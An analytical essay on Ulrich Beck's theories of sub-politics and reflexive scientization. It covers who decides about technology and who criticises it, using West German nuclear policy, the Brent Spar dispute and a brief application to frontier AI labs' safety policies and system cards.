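# Sub-politics and reflexive scientization: who decides about technology, and who criticises it

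## Beck's risk society and the question it raises

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) argued that rich industrial countries had become the main source of their own dangers. The book that made him famous, *Risk Society* (1992), first appeared in German in 1986 as *Risikogesellschaft*. Two of its claims concern the control of technology. Beck held that the decisions that change society most were now made in boardrooms and laboratories instead of parliaments, a shift he called sub-politics. He also held that science had become the leading critic of the hazards it helps to create, which he called reflexive scientization. Both claims are hard to understand without his picture of modern society.

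Beck came from Stolp in Pomerania (now Słupsk, Poland) and grew up in Hanover, according to DW's *Sociologist Ulrich Beck dead* (2015). He held a chair at the University of Bamberg from 1981 to 1992, and German colleagues already respected him for his research on inequality and labour markets. In the University of Bamberg's *In Remembrance of Ulrich Beck*, Laszlo Vaskovics recalls that the department only occasionally glimpsed the theory Beck was developing and understood afterwards what he had been doing. Beck then returned to Munich, and LMU Munich's *Personal Data* lists further posts in London and Paris. Chancellor Angela Merkel later appointed him to her Ethics Commission on a Safe Energy Supply.

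Beck wrote much of *Risk Society* outdoors, on a hill above a Bavarian lake, in a fast, essayistic style with frequent slogans. The book sold well beyond the universities. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, who introduced the English edition, put German sales at about 60,000 copies in five years. Very few works of post-war social science have sold as many, and most of those are textbooks.

Chernobyl was surely part of the reason. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and APuZ's *Tschernobyl* (2026) marks the fortieth anniversary. Accounts differ on whether the book came out before or after the accident. *Ein strategisch inszenierter Irrtum* (Zielcke 2011), an interview with Beck for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, puts publication a few weeks before the explosion. But in *Demokratisierung des Risikos?* (2010), a retrospective on the book, the historian Gabriele Metzler reports that Beck added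 a second preface about the accident shortly before printing, so the book must have come out afterwards. Deutschmann (2026) gives autumn 1986 as the date of publication. Beck had finished the manuscript by the time of the explosion, so the accident drew readers to a thesis he had already worked out.

Beck thought West Germany had begun to change in the early 1970s at the latest, and he took his examples from disputes already familiar to newspaper readers. On nuclear power, he pointed to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and argued that no private insurer would cover a nuclear plant. He also discussed gene technology, and listed human genetics with nuclear reactors and microelectronics as areas where a different society was taking shape.

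Beck was at his sharpest on chemicals. A 1985 report by West Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues had found DDT and related poisons in mothers' milk, often in significant concentrations, although the pesticides were no longer sold. The same report called the population's exposure to lead harmless "on average". Beck illustrated how an average can hide unequal exposure with the example of two men who have two apples. If one man eats both, they have still eaten one each on average.

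### Industrial society and risk society

In Beck's account, people in industrial society argue mainly about how much wealth each group gets and whether the shares are fair. When food is short, they tolerate a good deal of pollution. Once welfare states have made hunger less pressing and industry has grown large enough to do damage on a new scale, people also argue about who will be exposed to the harm that comes with producing wealth, who will pay for it and who will deny it. Beck uses the term "risk society" for a society in which this second argument has become central. He said that West Germany's conflicts were no longer only about scarcity, but not that it had already become a risk society.

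Beck acknowledged that danger is nothing new, but he thought modern hazards were different. Columbus risked his own life and those of his crew, while radioactive waste threatens people who have not yet been born. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century are said to have choked on its fumes before they could drown. Anyone could smell that pollution, unlike radiation. It came from a shortage of hygienic technology, whereas Beck traced the hazards of his own day to industrial overproduction.

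Beck's central claim, on page 183 of the English edition, is that modern societies can no longer blame their dangers on something outside themselves, such as gods, nature or their own ignorance, as earlier societies could. He argued that the great modern hazards come from decisions, and from knowledge that works. A reactor, for example, can poison a continent because the physics behind it is right. Twenty-five years later, after the disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant, he applied the same reasoning to an earthquake, telling Zielcke that there are no catastrophes in nature, only dramatic changes. The earthquake and tsunami, he said, had become a catastrophe because the power stations they struck had inadequate safety technology.

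The claim is easy to overstate, because ignorance still plays a part in Beck's account. Elsewhere in the book he writes that the consequences of technology become harder to calculate as its powers grow. The fair reading is that successful knowledge gives people the power to do harm, but nobody knows enough about where the harm will occur.

Ordinary people are in the worst position to find out. Most of the hazards that interested Beck have no smell or colour, and people need instruments and theories to detect them. Beck (1987) described the public's knowledge of the danger from Chernobyl as "knowledge" at fourth hand, which people had to believe in although the world they could see had not changed. Lash and Wynne give the example of Cumbria, in the north of England, where rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hill farms. It stayed there far longer than scientists had predicted,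 and many sheep farmers began to suspect the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. Scientists insisted that they could tell the two sources apart, but the farmers had no way to check, and many had children or friends who worked at Sellafield.

Some of the book has aged badly. Its most famous slogan is that need is hierarchical and smog is democratic, meaning that rich and poor breathe the same air. Metzler calls the predicted democratization of risks and opportunities a half-truth, since family origin and schooling continued to shape inequality in Germany. She also quotes an early reviewer, the sociologist Hartmut Esser, who thought Beck's world was closer to that of people who can write books about the world's troubles beside a glittering lake than to that of people who have to make ends meet. Beck is more careful than his slogan. He says outright that some people suffer more from these hazards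 than others, and the story of the apples makes the same point. The objection also doesn't affect the argument on page 183, because a hazard that falls mostly on the poor can still come from a decision.

Beck's theory uses the word "risk" inconsistently. He defines it as a way of dealing with the hazards of modernization, but a page later he says that by risks he means above all radioactivity, which is itself a hazard. Metzler notes that Beck never properly separated the two meanings, although other sociologists soon did.

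### What "reflexive" means

Beck called the larger process reflexive modernization. In the nineteenth century, modernization broke up a feudal world of inherited rank and religious authority and set out to master a nature that people did not yet understand. By the late twentieth century, Beck argued, it had no feudal world or unmastered nature left to work on and had begun to transform industrial society itself, including the factory job, the nuclear family and the belief that technical progress is good for everyone. He thought industrial society was leaving the stage "via the back stairs of side effects", undone by its own success rather than by revolution or breakdown.

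Beck's basic meaning of "reflexive" is close to that of a reflexive verb, in which the action comes back to whoever performs it. Modern society runs into the consequences of what it has done, whether or not anybody is thinking about them. A forest that dies from industrial emissions is a case of reflexivity even if no one has yet connected its death with the emissions. The word is easily confused with "reflective", but reflection, in which people notice the consequences, argue about them and perhaps change course, comes later, if at all. Beck writes of a "latent" reflexivity that science has yet to become conscious of, so the term can hardly mean conscious thought.

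Rasborg (2021), in *Reflexive Modernity*, calls this "structural reflexivity", stresses that Beck distinguished it from individual self-reflection, and suspects that even the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman confused the two. In one of the *Abstracts* (2005) from Soziale Welt, a German sociology journal that Beck co-edited, Michael Heinlein, Daniel Levy and Natan Sznaider connect Beck's term with "reflex" and propose adding reflection to it. In another, Manfred Moldaschl complains that the theory's own representatives use the term in different ways and have never developed it enough for empirical research.

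In Beck's theory, a society facing its own hazards may deny them or learn nothing from them, so whether anyone learns, and who, has to be investigated case by case. If "reflexive" meant "thoughtful", the theory would instead imply that such a society will learn from its hazards.

### Side effects

Beck uses "side effect" to mean a consequence that people treat as outside the purpose of a decision, and therefore as nobody's decision. His best example begins with a chemical works that produces toxic waste. Someone puts the waste in a dump, which leaks into the groundwater. Industry then sells additives to purify the drinking water. If the additives make people ill, there are medicines, which have side effects of their own, and a health service to deal with those. At each step a specialist solves one problem and creates another for a different specialist, and nobody in the chain ever decides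 that the tap water should be bad.

Beck repeatedly notes that these side effects are no longer really unseen. By the time a second factory builds a second dump, everyone concerned can know about groundwater. The consequence remains a side effect because of how people assign responsibility. The managers answer for the product and the engineers for the process, but no one is responsible for the well. Beck later called this organized irresponsibility. He told Zielcke that after a disaster nearly every attempt to legally tie a particular harm to a particular decision-maker fails, and that no economist who built the risk models behind the 2008 financial crisis had had to justify himself in public. "Nearly every" is a strong claim, and he gave no count of cases to support it, though the mechanism is plausible without it.

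### Why AI companies invite the question

Beck's book is forty years old, and the industry that now best fits its description, frontier AI, did not exist when he wrote it. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab may publish a frontier safety policy, its own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When it releases a new model, it may also publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, hazards and safeguards.

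*Risk Society* does not discuss AI labs, and the closest it comes is a passing mention of microelectronics. Its argument might not hold when extended to AI labs.

Still, the attempt is understandable. As in the passage on page 183, the dangers that the labs test for come from a product that works. A model that is better at chemistry or at finding flaws in software is more useful to nearly everyone, including people who want to poison or rob somebody. In a frontier safety policy, the company that wants to sell the model also settles how much danger is acceptable for a great many people who had no part in writing the policy, which raises the question of who decides about technology. A system card raises the question of who criticises it, because the manufacturer sets out what is wrong with its own product. Readers can take that as a sign of unusual candour or as a reason to ask what the manufacturer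 left out.

None of this proves that Beck was right. Companies have always made decisions that affected strangers, and car makers crash-test their own cars. The labs would confirm his argument only if two factual claims are true, that the important choices escape elected governments and that criticism from inside the industry carries more weight than criticism from anywhere else.

*Risk Society* cannot settle the two claims about technology. Beck warned in the preface that he was not doing empirical social research and that he offered his theory "without any methodological safeguards". Metzler finds the book's evidence often vague. Encyclopedia.com's entry *reflexive modernization* makes a harsher objection, that the theory is too abstract to test even in principle. That may be true of Beck's broad account of the epochs of modernity, but the two claims about technology can be tested, because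 one can find out who took a given decision, when a parliament first debated it, and who published the first evidence of harm.

A theory can define its terms and make predictions. Evidence that legislatures settle the main questions before a technology spreads would count against Beck's theory. A case history, such as that of test-tube babies or gene splicing, can show whether the experiment or the law came first and who raised the alarm. It cannot show that the case is typical, and historians tend to pick dramatic cases. Showing what is typical requires a statistical study, such as one comparing firms that joined a self-regulation scheme with similar firms that stayed out. Researchers have done such studies for some older industries, but how far their results apply to AI is debatable.

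Documents are easier to obtain. A company's safety policy shows what it promised and when, but is weak evidence of what it will do when keeping the promise gets expensive. Only events show that, and the public often learns of them from the company itself.

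## The theory of sub-politics: how decisions leave parliament

Beck begins his argument about who decides with a person who has two roles. As a citizen (*citoyen*), she votes, may join a party and expects the government to act within the law and with her consent. As a market actor (*bourgeois*), she runs a firm or works for one and looks after her own interests. Beck argues that industrial society applied democratic rules only to the citizen (p. 183). A government that wants to lower the speed limit has to go through a public procedure, and voters can punish it afterwards, while a company that wants to replace half its clerks with machines needs little more than the money to do so.

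Beck thinks people put up with this because they held two beliefs. They thought that technical progress would make people better off, and that nobody really chose its direction, because competition and engineering left only one way forward. Anyone who believes both has nothing left to vote on. In Beck's words, "Progress replaces voting" (p. 184). He calls progress a type of consent in advance to goals that nobody has named and consequences that nobody knows. He says the simplest rules of democracy would require people to know the goals of a change, discuss them and vote.

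The beliefs were reasonable enough at the time. In post-war West Germany, growth visibly rebuilt the country and brought ordinary households things that only the rich had owned. Unions and employers fought over the "social consequences" of new machinery, such as lost jobs and devalued skills, but both accepted the machinery itself. Beck disliked the phrase because it lets people argue for years about the harm a technology does without questioning the technology.

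He also names two conditions that made the arrangement tolerable until about 1970. Class inequality was so visible that expanding the welfare state was an obvious task for politicians, and new technology did not yet cause more change than a government could handle. Holzer and Sørensen, in *Politik i det refleksive moderne*, a Danish article on Beck's concept, add that elected politicians could weigh the drawbacks of economic decisions against the benefits as long as both fell mainly on the same people within one national welfare state. Politicians can't do this with fallout from a reactor in another country. Holzer and Sørensen also doubt, in a parenthesis, whether politicians ever steered society as firmly as this implies.

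### Between politics and private business

Beck argued that by the 1980s people no longer looked to parliamentary debates for signs of how society would change. Unelected firms and laboratories developing microelectronics, reactors and human genetics were changing how people lived, which is what voters expect politicians to do. Beck put them in a separate category, which he called sub-politics. On page 186 he writes that the scale of the changes they set off "varies inversely with their legitimation".

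A reader could take this as a law that the bigger a change is, the fewer people have approved it. Beck measures neither the size of changes nor how many people approve them, so in that form the claim is little more than a slogan. He gives a better version on page 203, where he says that the public is losing its faith in progress just as technology speeds up, and that this loss doesn't affect the course technology takes. This version describes what happens over time, and it could be contradicted by cases in which public distrust stopped or redirected a technology.

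Beck's example is genetic technology. Parliaments hold hearings, churches protest and even scientists who believe in progress feel uneasy, but he compares all this to "an obituary for decisions taken long ago". He then corrects himself and says there may never have been a decision, since no committee ever met to ask whether the age of human genetics should begin.

In a footnote on page 235, Beck explains why he calls this politics. Most people use the word for the defence of power and interests and the efforts to justify them. In this chapter he uses it for "the structuring and changing of living conditions", which a laboratory can also do. Holzer and Sørensen explain that the prefix "sub" is there because the laboratory lacks at least one feature of ordinary politics, the need to justify itself through democratic procedures. The prefix does not mean that sub-politics is less important.

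Firms and professions also act more directly than parliaments. A parliament works through laws, subsidies and public information, which take time to have an effect, and critics can use that time to correct a mistake. In a company, the managers who choose a course also carry it out. Beck says they hold legislative and executive power at once, with no separation of powers. His extreme case is medicine, where clinics were producing children by in vitro fertilization while expert commissions were still writing their reports.

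The researchers who transform family life are mostly employees who have careers to think about and can be dismissed. They may have no influence outside their field. Beck thinks this is typical of sub-politics, in which people can change a society enormously without intending to and without becoming more powerful themselves (p. 212). A politician would need a majority to make even a smaller change.

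Beck's pages on office and factory automation have probably aged best. He points out that a computer is programmable, so it does not dictate how a firm should organize its work. Managers have to know what kind of organization they want before they can use it properly, so they can no longer claim that the technology left them no choice. Beck thought most studies in the 1980s missed this point because they focused on how many jobs the computer would destroy and which skills it would devalue.

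In one of Beck's examples, banks that install cash machines hand part of the teller's work to customers, who are not paid for it but gain access to their accounts at all hours. In another, a firm keeps every job but changes who supervises whom by changing who receives which information, and the union may find nothing to negotiate about. He also expected electronic monitoring of results to replace orders from a visible superior. Beck called these forecasts "semi-empirical", though he had little data. They nevertheless resemble familiar practices, such as customers booking their own flights and employees working to a dashboard.

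Beck also drew a hopeful conclusion from them. If managers could have chosen differently, the public can ask for their reasons, and he expected that companies would have to argue for their methods or lose customers. He admitted that this had barely begun. The chemical industry had started to answer accusations with full-page advertisements, but unemployment was so high that most firms could still defend themselves by pointing only to the jobs they provided.

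### Borrowed legitimacy

Timing matters most in the chapter's discussion of technology policy (pp. 212–214). A company alone decides how to invest and puts a technology to use. It plans in secret so that competitors can't copy it, and politicians hear of a decision after the company has made it. By then the investment has to earn a return, so anyone who objects endangers the firm's capital, its employees' jobs and, through both, the government's economic policy. Earlier objectors, even if they had known of the plans, would have had little evidence because the side effects were still hard to assess.

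Governments are late for another reason. Beck quotes the political scientist Martin Jänicke, who pointed out that today's industrial problems come from yesterday's investments and inventions from the day before. The authorities respond tomorrow at best, and their measures perhaps take effect the day after that.

The government has to answer for technologies that industry chose. When a poison turns up in the groundwater, voters blame the ministry, although no minister decided to produce it. Beck says that industry has only "borrowed legitimacy" (p. 213). It makes the decision, and elected politicians repeatedly have to justify it afterwards to an increasingly critical public. If they said they had no part in it, they would be admitting that they are not in charge, so they present the new technology to voters as their own idea (p. 187).

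The mechanism is convincing, and it requires only that investors want their money back and ministers want to be re-elected. Rustin observes in *Incomplete Modernity*, a review of *Risk Society*, that a rationalizing mode of thought is the shaping force in Beck's account of change. That may be true of the book as a whole, but this part of Beck's argument could do without it.

Beck is less convincing about the state, which he treats as arriving after the important decisions have been made. He grants that governments pay for research but says, without offering evidence, that their influence on its goals remains secondary. Nuclear power fits this account badly, because the West German state wanted the technology and did not simply adopt a decision made by others. Parliament passed an Atomic Energy Act in 1959, before any German reactor had supplied the grid, both to promote the industry and to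 protect people from it. In Beck's own account of the protests against nuclear plants, the state confronts citizens directly while employers and unions look on.

It is also unclear whether parliaments ever had the power that Beck says they are losing. He writes on page 223 that it "migrates" from politics to sub-politics, but on page 228 that technical innovation had been exempt from democratic control "from the outset". The two statements are consistent only if they concern different powers. Parliaments gained some control over the market while building the welfare state, and Beck thinks that control was weakening. They never had much control over inventions, but this mattered less when inventions had smaller effects. So when Beck writes that decisions leave parliament, he mostly means that the important decisions now arise in areas where parliament has never had much say.

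### Courts, newspapers and citizens' groups

Beck also thought that parliaments were losing power because democracy was working. This half of his thesis gets less attention, perhaps because it is less pessimistic.

Critics had been complaining about the decline of parliament for decades. Some blamed party leaders and civil servants, or technical experts whose advice left politicians with nothing to decide. Others blamed organized interest groups that presented ministers with finished agreements. Marxists went furthest and saw the state as a management committee for the ruling class. Beck objects that all of them still assumed politics had a single centre and disagreed only about who had captured it.

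He calls the model behind this a "democratic monarchy", in which voters choose a ruler for four years and then go back to being subjects. But people tend to use their rights, and each right they use gives somebody outside parliament a means of interfering with the government. In Germany, collective bargaining already leaves the central questions of employment policy to unions and employers, and the state has to stay neutral in labour disputes.

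Courts are Beck's most detailed example. In a dispute about a reactor, experts contradict each other, so the judge has to decide for himself, and he has partly decided already when he chooses which experts to hear. (Beck's theory of science explains why experts had begun to disagree in public.) By the 1980s, opponents of a nuclear plant went to court almost routinely, and officials had to plan without knowing how long a case would take or how it would end.

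Newspapers and television have a similar effect. Beck remarks that an agency may commission an expensive scientific study and then hardly notice it until a mass-circulation paper reports the findings. Officials read the news magazine *Der Spiegel* rather than the study, because they know that everybody else has read the magazine. A headline about toxins in a refuse dump can change the political agenda overnight. Beck also notes that editors depend on circulation and owners, and that they can set priorities for politicians but cannot make decisions for them.

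About 10 per cent of German voters switched parties between elections in 1963. By the mid-1980s, studies put the figure at between 20 and 40 per cent, so parties could no longer count on their voters. People also joined local action groups and protest movements, and some physicians, chemists and nuclear physicists began to practise their professions in openly critical ways. Beck includes private life in sub-politics too. Governments base pension plans on assumptions about how many children people will have, for example, but they have no right to tell anyone to have them.

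The state survives in Beck's account and keeps foreign policy, the army and the police. He notes that since the nineteenth century, police equipment has tended to improve as citizens have become more active.

Beck's examples are stronger evidence that cabinets and ministries have lost control than that parliaments have. When a court stops a power station, it applies a law that some parliament passed, often one that gave the neighbours a right to sue. Beck knows this and says that people fought for these rights in parliaments, but it weakens the claim that power is leaving parliament. Although the government loses the case, the court is enforcing the legislature's statute, and a parliament that dislikes the outcome can often change that statute.

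The two halves of the thesis also conflict unless they are qualified. On page 199 Beck writes that the new political culture has become an important influence on techno-economic development in Germany, but on page 203 he writes that the public's loss of faith changes nothing about the course of technology. Perhaps protest works against large, visible plants that need a site and a permit, but not against a method that spreads from one clinic or office to the next. Beck never makes this distinction, though it would fit his examples.

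### Three futures

The chapter ends with three scenarios, which Beck says do not exclude one another. He calls the first "back to industrial society" and thinks it is the probable future, since most politicians and scientists, on the left as well as the right, already favour it. Its supporters put economic growth first, especially when unemployment is high, and treat hazards as technical problems that somebody will solve later, perhaps at a profit.

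Beck complains that governments limit their own power to act when they promise industry that they won't interfere. When forests start dying, voters demand that someone step in. He cites the German disputes over catalytic converters and motorway speed limits, in which ministers announced remedies and then repeatedly held them back. If this continues, people may lose patience with the rules of democracy as well as with politicians. Writing in a country that had lived under dictatorship, Beck warns that they may call for a "strong hand".

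Beck also sees a way for politicians to regain some influence, because hazards divide businesses. A rule on exhaust fumes costs car makers money but creates a market for makers of catalytic converters, so a minister who wants to regulate car makers can find an ally in the converter makers. He concludes that politicians who admit a hazard gain room to act, while those who deny it end up defending something they cannot control.

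His second scenario extends democracy to technology. Its basic demand is that parliaments debate a technology such as microelectronics before the fundamental decisions about its use are made. Parliaments could also monitor what companies develop, special "modernization parliaments" of experts from several disciplines could examine and approve plans, and citizens' groups could take part in research policy. A variant copies the welfare state. Societies first denied that industry caused poverty, then recognized the problem and eventually insured people against it. They could likewise recognize and insure against the harm from pollution, through new agencies and a health insurance scheme modelled on old-age pensions, and could stop requiring victims to prove which factory made them ill.

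Beck has some sympathy for the plan but rejects it. He expects it to create bureaucratic obstacles to automation and research, and he fears the authority it would give official scientists. His main objection is that the plan assumes a control centre, which modern society lacks.

This conclusion seems hasty. Parliament can forbid the sale of a product until somebody has checked it, even if parliament is not the centre of society. West Germany had been doing that with medicines since 1978, when a law took effect requiring companies to get approval before they sold a new drug. The approval process was slow and expensive for the companies, as Beck would have predicted, but it made their decisions to sell new drugs subject to a prior public decision.

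Beck prefers the third scenario, "differential politics". Since nobody can gather all these decisions in one place, he wants to strengthen the people who can object to them. He thinks courts and media must be strong and independent, but that the past has shown they are not enough, because outsiders often lack the technical knowledge to see a danger or to know that a safer method exists. Criticism must also come from inside, so engineers should be free to report the hazards they see and produce at work. Beck compares this freedom to the right to strike, which workers also had to fight for. Parliament would protect existing rights, set the legal framework and look for agreement, while innovation would mostly come from elsewhere.

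The idea is attractive but has two serious problems. Companies would not grant their engineers this freedom voluntarily, so a parliament would have to impose it, which requires some of the power that Beck says parliaments are losing. And even if an engineer can publish her warning and keep her job, nobody has to act on it, and the product can still go on sale. Beck admits that the institutions he has in mind are "a completely unwritten page", and he declines to describe in detail how they would work.

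### Round tables and an oil buoy

He went further in "The Reinvention of Politics", his essay in *Reflexive Modernization* by Beck, Giddens and Lash (1994). There he proposed round tables at which companies, officials, experts and citizens would negotiate about hazardous projects, and set five conditions for them:

- Nobody assumes that the authorities and their experts know best what is good for everyone.
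- Social relevance decides who may take part, so specialists can't restrict the circle to themselves.
- The decision is still open, and the participants know it. A meeting to sell a finished plan doesn't count.
- The negotiation takes place in public rather than between experts and decision-makers behind closed doors.
- The participants agree on their own rules for debating and voting, and bind themselves to them.

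Beck hoped such forums would encourage precaution and make it harder to impose the unavoidable sacrifices on one group, though he did not promise that they would end in agreement. In *Nalézání politična*, a lecture published in Czech, Beck (1996) again connects a "reflexive democracy" with how the ecological crisis had politicized society.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. If Beck is right about business secrecy, a company has usually made its decision before it would consider inviting anyone to discuss it. A forum may work for choosing the site of a waste incinerator, because the builder needs the neighbours' cooperation and can't quickly move the plant to another district. It is much harder to see why a firm would show its product plans to people who might leak them to a competitor.

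In 1995 a dispute over the Brent Spar, a huge oil storage buoy in the North Sea, gave Beck a case that fit his theory of sub-politics. Shell planned to sink the buoy in the deep Atlantic, and the British government had approved the plan. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy at the end of April. Motorists boycotted Shell's petrol stations, above all in Germany, where politicians of several parties supported the protest and Chancellor Helmut Kohl raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major. Shell abandoned the plan on 20 June, the same day Major defended it in the House of Commons.

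For Beck this was sub-politics from below on an international scale. By buying their petrol from competitors, drivers in one country had overturned a company's decision that another country's government had approved. He was also struck by the unlikely alliance of Kohl and Greenpeace.

The case also shows problems with protest. Greenpeace had greatly overestimated how much oil was left in the buoy, and it apologized to Shell that September. Scientists still disagreed about whether dismantling the buoy on land was better for the environment. And if the boardroom lacks legitimacy, the boycott has a similar problem, because British voters could remove Major but not Greenpeace, let alone the drivers of Hamburg. Beck can reply that the boycott, unlike Shell's planning, took place in public, where anybody could argue with it. That openness is a real difference, but it falls well short of a mandate.

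### A boardroom and a boycott

Shell's board and Shell's angry customers were both practising sub-politics, according to Beck. Can one word really cover the two?

Holzer and Sørensen call the concept of sub-politics Janus-faced. The problem is that Beck finds sub-politics both where people are arguing about alternatives and where nobody is arguing. Holzer and Sørensen keep the word but insist on distinguishing two kinds. "Passive" sub-politics is influence that escapes public scrutiny, such as a multinational company's decision with effects far beyond the company. "Active" sub-politics openly challenges what everyone had taken for granted, and social movements do most of the challenging. This distinction matches the one between techno-economic sub-politics and sub-politics from below. The label "passive" is a little unfortunate, because it fits the public but not a board that invests a billion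 in a new technology.

Holzer and Sørensen also worry that the idea of sub-politics has no natural limit, and they use two other theorists to show this. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens writes of "life politics", by which he means choices about how to live, such as what to eat or whether to marry, that change society when enough people make them. The German political scientist Michael Greven argues that modern people have to decide so much for themselves that almost anything can become political. Holzer and Sørensen reply that if all decisions are politics, there is no reason to distinguish sub-politics from politics, or politics from anything else. They suggest that the function of politics is to produce decisions that bind a whole group, including the people who make them, and one person's choice of what to eat does not bind a group.

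Brown (2015), in *Politicizing science*, makes the most useful proposal, which is to separate the adjective "political" from the noun "politics". A thing is political if it has political causes or effects, as a reactor does. Politics is an activity in which people deliberately try to reach decisions that bind everyone, in a situation of power and conflict. Brown compares the difference to that between edible food and food that somebody is eating. He also warns that if science is always politics, nobody can turn it into politics, and campaigners who bring a laboratory's work into public debate would have achieved nothing.

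By Brown's distinction, an investment in automation is political because of its effects, and it becomes a matter of politics when people contest it. Beck missed this because his footnote defines politics entirely by its effects on living conditions. But when nobody contests a decision because nobody has heard of it, Brown's version can miss that this silence may be the most important fact about the decision. He partly addresses this with the term "suppressed politics", which he takes from the political theorist Mark Warren and uses for power relations in which the conflict stays hidden.

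Another of Brown's tests is whether people can leave. He would not normally call a disagreement among researchers politics if they can simply go their separate ways. By this test the boardroom is more political than one would expect, because it makes decisions that people cannot escape. A family whose well is contaminated, for example, can't opt out of the groundwater. The boycott is less political by this test, since a driver who dislikes Shell can fill up elsewhere, but it has the purpose and open conflict that the boardroom lacks.

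De Vries (2007), in *What is political in sub-politics*, argues that the discussion pays too little attention to the object of politics. He mainly criticises scholars of science and technology who want more public participation in technical decisions. He says that they picture political actors as "mini-kings", people with interests and plans that they want carried out. This is the old idea of the sovereign on a smaller scale, and de Vries turns to Aristotle for an account that gives more weight to the object. In the Brent Spar affair, the mini-king picture would lead someone to ask whether Shell or Greenpeace got its way. De Vries's approach would also require asking what was at issue, which might have been the disposal of one steel tank, the disposal of the next four hundred, or whether dumping waste at sea is acceptable at all.

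In *Turning Around Politics*, Latour (2007) answered de Vries by distinguishing five successive meanings of "political", of which Brown describes the first and the last. An issue is political in the first sense as soon as something new joins the world that people share. One of Latour's examples is the discovery of planets around other stars. An issue is political in the fifth sense when it has become routine, like the sewers of Paris, which once caused bitter argument and could do so again. The distinction helps in thinking about a technology with a long history, but Brown objects that discoveries and sewers need not involve any conflict between people, and it is hard to see what discovering a planet has in common with a boycott.

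In *On the Political* (2005), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe instead accuses Beck and Giddens of removing conflict from politics. She argues that politics needs opponents with incompatible projects and lasting collective identities, and that Beck replaces them with individuals and shifting alliances who debate hazards as if deep divisions of power no longer existed. Beck's chapter 8 contains evidence for this. He says the choice is no longer between capitalism and socialism, and he gives parliaments the job of settling disputes and producing consensus.

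But it is unfair as a general description of Beck. His chapter is full of police, lawsuits and protest, and he says that battles over interests should be fought in business and in science. He and Mouffe actually disagree about whether the same people oppose each other every time. In Beck's account, a union may side with its employer over a reactor and fight him over wages a week later. His view looks right for the Brent Spar. Mouffe's objection is stronger where one group keeps winning on every issue, which Beck would be slow to notice because he focuses on changing coalitions.

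The term "sub-politics" can cover both corporate decisions and boycotts, but only in the sense that both bypass the institutions of representative government. They have little else in common, and an argument that moves from one to the other without saying so will go wrong. The growth of protest, if anything, suggests that firms escape control less, so it is not evidence that they escape it.

### What would count against the thesis

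Beck's theory is hard to refute because its concept of sub-politics is so broad. Shell sinking its buoy would be techno-economic sub-politics, and drivers stopping it would be sub-politics from below. Only an elected legislature settling the matter could count against the theory, so the test has to concern legislatures.

Beck expects parliaments to pass laws about technology, but only after companies have committed their money, and he expects those laws to deal with the consequences of the technology without changing the technology itself. The existence of a law therefore doesn't count against his theory. A parliament would count against it if it took up the question before the main investments, had the power to refuse, and got companies to do something they would not otherwise have done. Drug licensing comes close because the decision precedes the sale, although by then the company has chosen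 what to develop and spent its money on research. Binding rules for AI models that applied before anyone trained them would be a clearer case.

The other half of Beck's thesis, that courts, media and citizens' groups have become independent centres of power, needs its own evidence. He has overestimated their influence if they win only where a government has already changed its mind, or if companies usually wait for the protest to pass and then carry on. The Brent Spar case can't settle this, since it became famous precisely because the protesters won.

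The history of German nuclear power, which Beck often used as an example of parliament's weakness, supports both sides of the argument. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, the Bundestag voted by a large majority to close the country's reactors, and the last three shut down in April 2023. An elected legislature ended an entire industry, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no criticism can stop a technology. But the vote came half a century after the first reactor had supplied the grid, it followed decades of protest as well as the disaster in Japan, and the industry left behind waste for which Germany still had no permanent store.

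## The theory of reflexive scientization: science as critic of its own products

The people who fought German reactors for decades found physicists who agreed with them, and judges then had to choose between experts who contradicted each other. Chapter 7 of *Risk Society* (pp. 155–182) explains how such disputes became normal. Beck begins by observing that scientists help cause modern hazards, supply the terms and instruments other people need to recognize them, and then offer the remedies. As a result, more and more scientists work on problems that other scientists helped create.

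### Doubt inside, certainty outside

Beck calls the earlier phase of modern science primary scientization. From the nineteenth century until well into the twentieth, scientists mostly applied their methods to things that science had not yet affected, such as untreated diseases and inherited customs. When something went wrong, they could blame nature or tradition, since scientists had not created either of them.

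Beck thinks the history of science has always been more a history of mistakes than of acquired knowledge (p. 159). Scientists were protected from outside criticism because they discussed the mistakes among themselves. Everyone within the profession was supposed to doubt everything, but they presented their results to outsiders as settled and put objections down to ignorance. Beck sees a commercial reason for this, since clients pay for knowledge and not for falsified hypotheses or ingenious self-doubt (p. 164). A profession had to sell certainty before it could afford what he calls the "luxury of skepticism", meaning basic research.

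Even when a technique did harm, experts could benefit by saying that research had not yet gone far enough and asking for money to continue it. Their critics had no science of their own and could not show otherwise. But Beck thinks this arrangement was bound to undermine itself, because a scientific claim, unlike a religious dogma, comes with standards for criticizing it. Sooner or later somebody would apply those standards to science and its products.

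He dates the change loosely, writing on page 169 that until the 1960s science could count on a public that believed in it. Brian Wynne, the British sociologist of science who helped to introduce the English edition of *Risk Society*, doubts that such a public ever existed. In *May the sheep safely graze?* (1996), which appeared in Spanish as *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?* (2004), he cites Ian Welsh's finding that many people in Britain distrusted the nuclear industry from its early years, long before its experts quarrelled in public. He also cites a study of people who lived near hazardous chemical plants. Most of them said they would go to the company first for information because they thought it had a duty to tell them, yet they trusted it less than any other source.

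Wynne concludes that people may keep quiet only because they depend on the experts and see no alternative. His argument is mainly a criticism of Giddens, but it also counts against Beck's dates. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism, which requires only that the public have no scientific arguments of its own, whatever people privately think.

### Science against science

Reflexive scientization begins when scientists study a world that already contains the results of earlier science. A toxicologist who tests river water for pesticides is examining a product of chemistry. Chemists can no longer keep their mistakes within chemistry, because scientists in rival disciplines can build reputations by finding them. Beck writes that science now faces all the scepticism and contempt that scientists in one field can show another (p. 160). A hostile biologist can attack a chemist's methods, and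 so has more influence than earlier opponents of progress, who were angry but mostly powerless.

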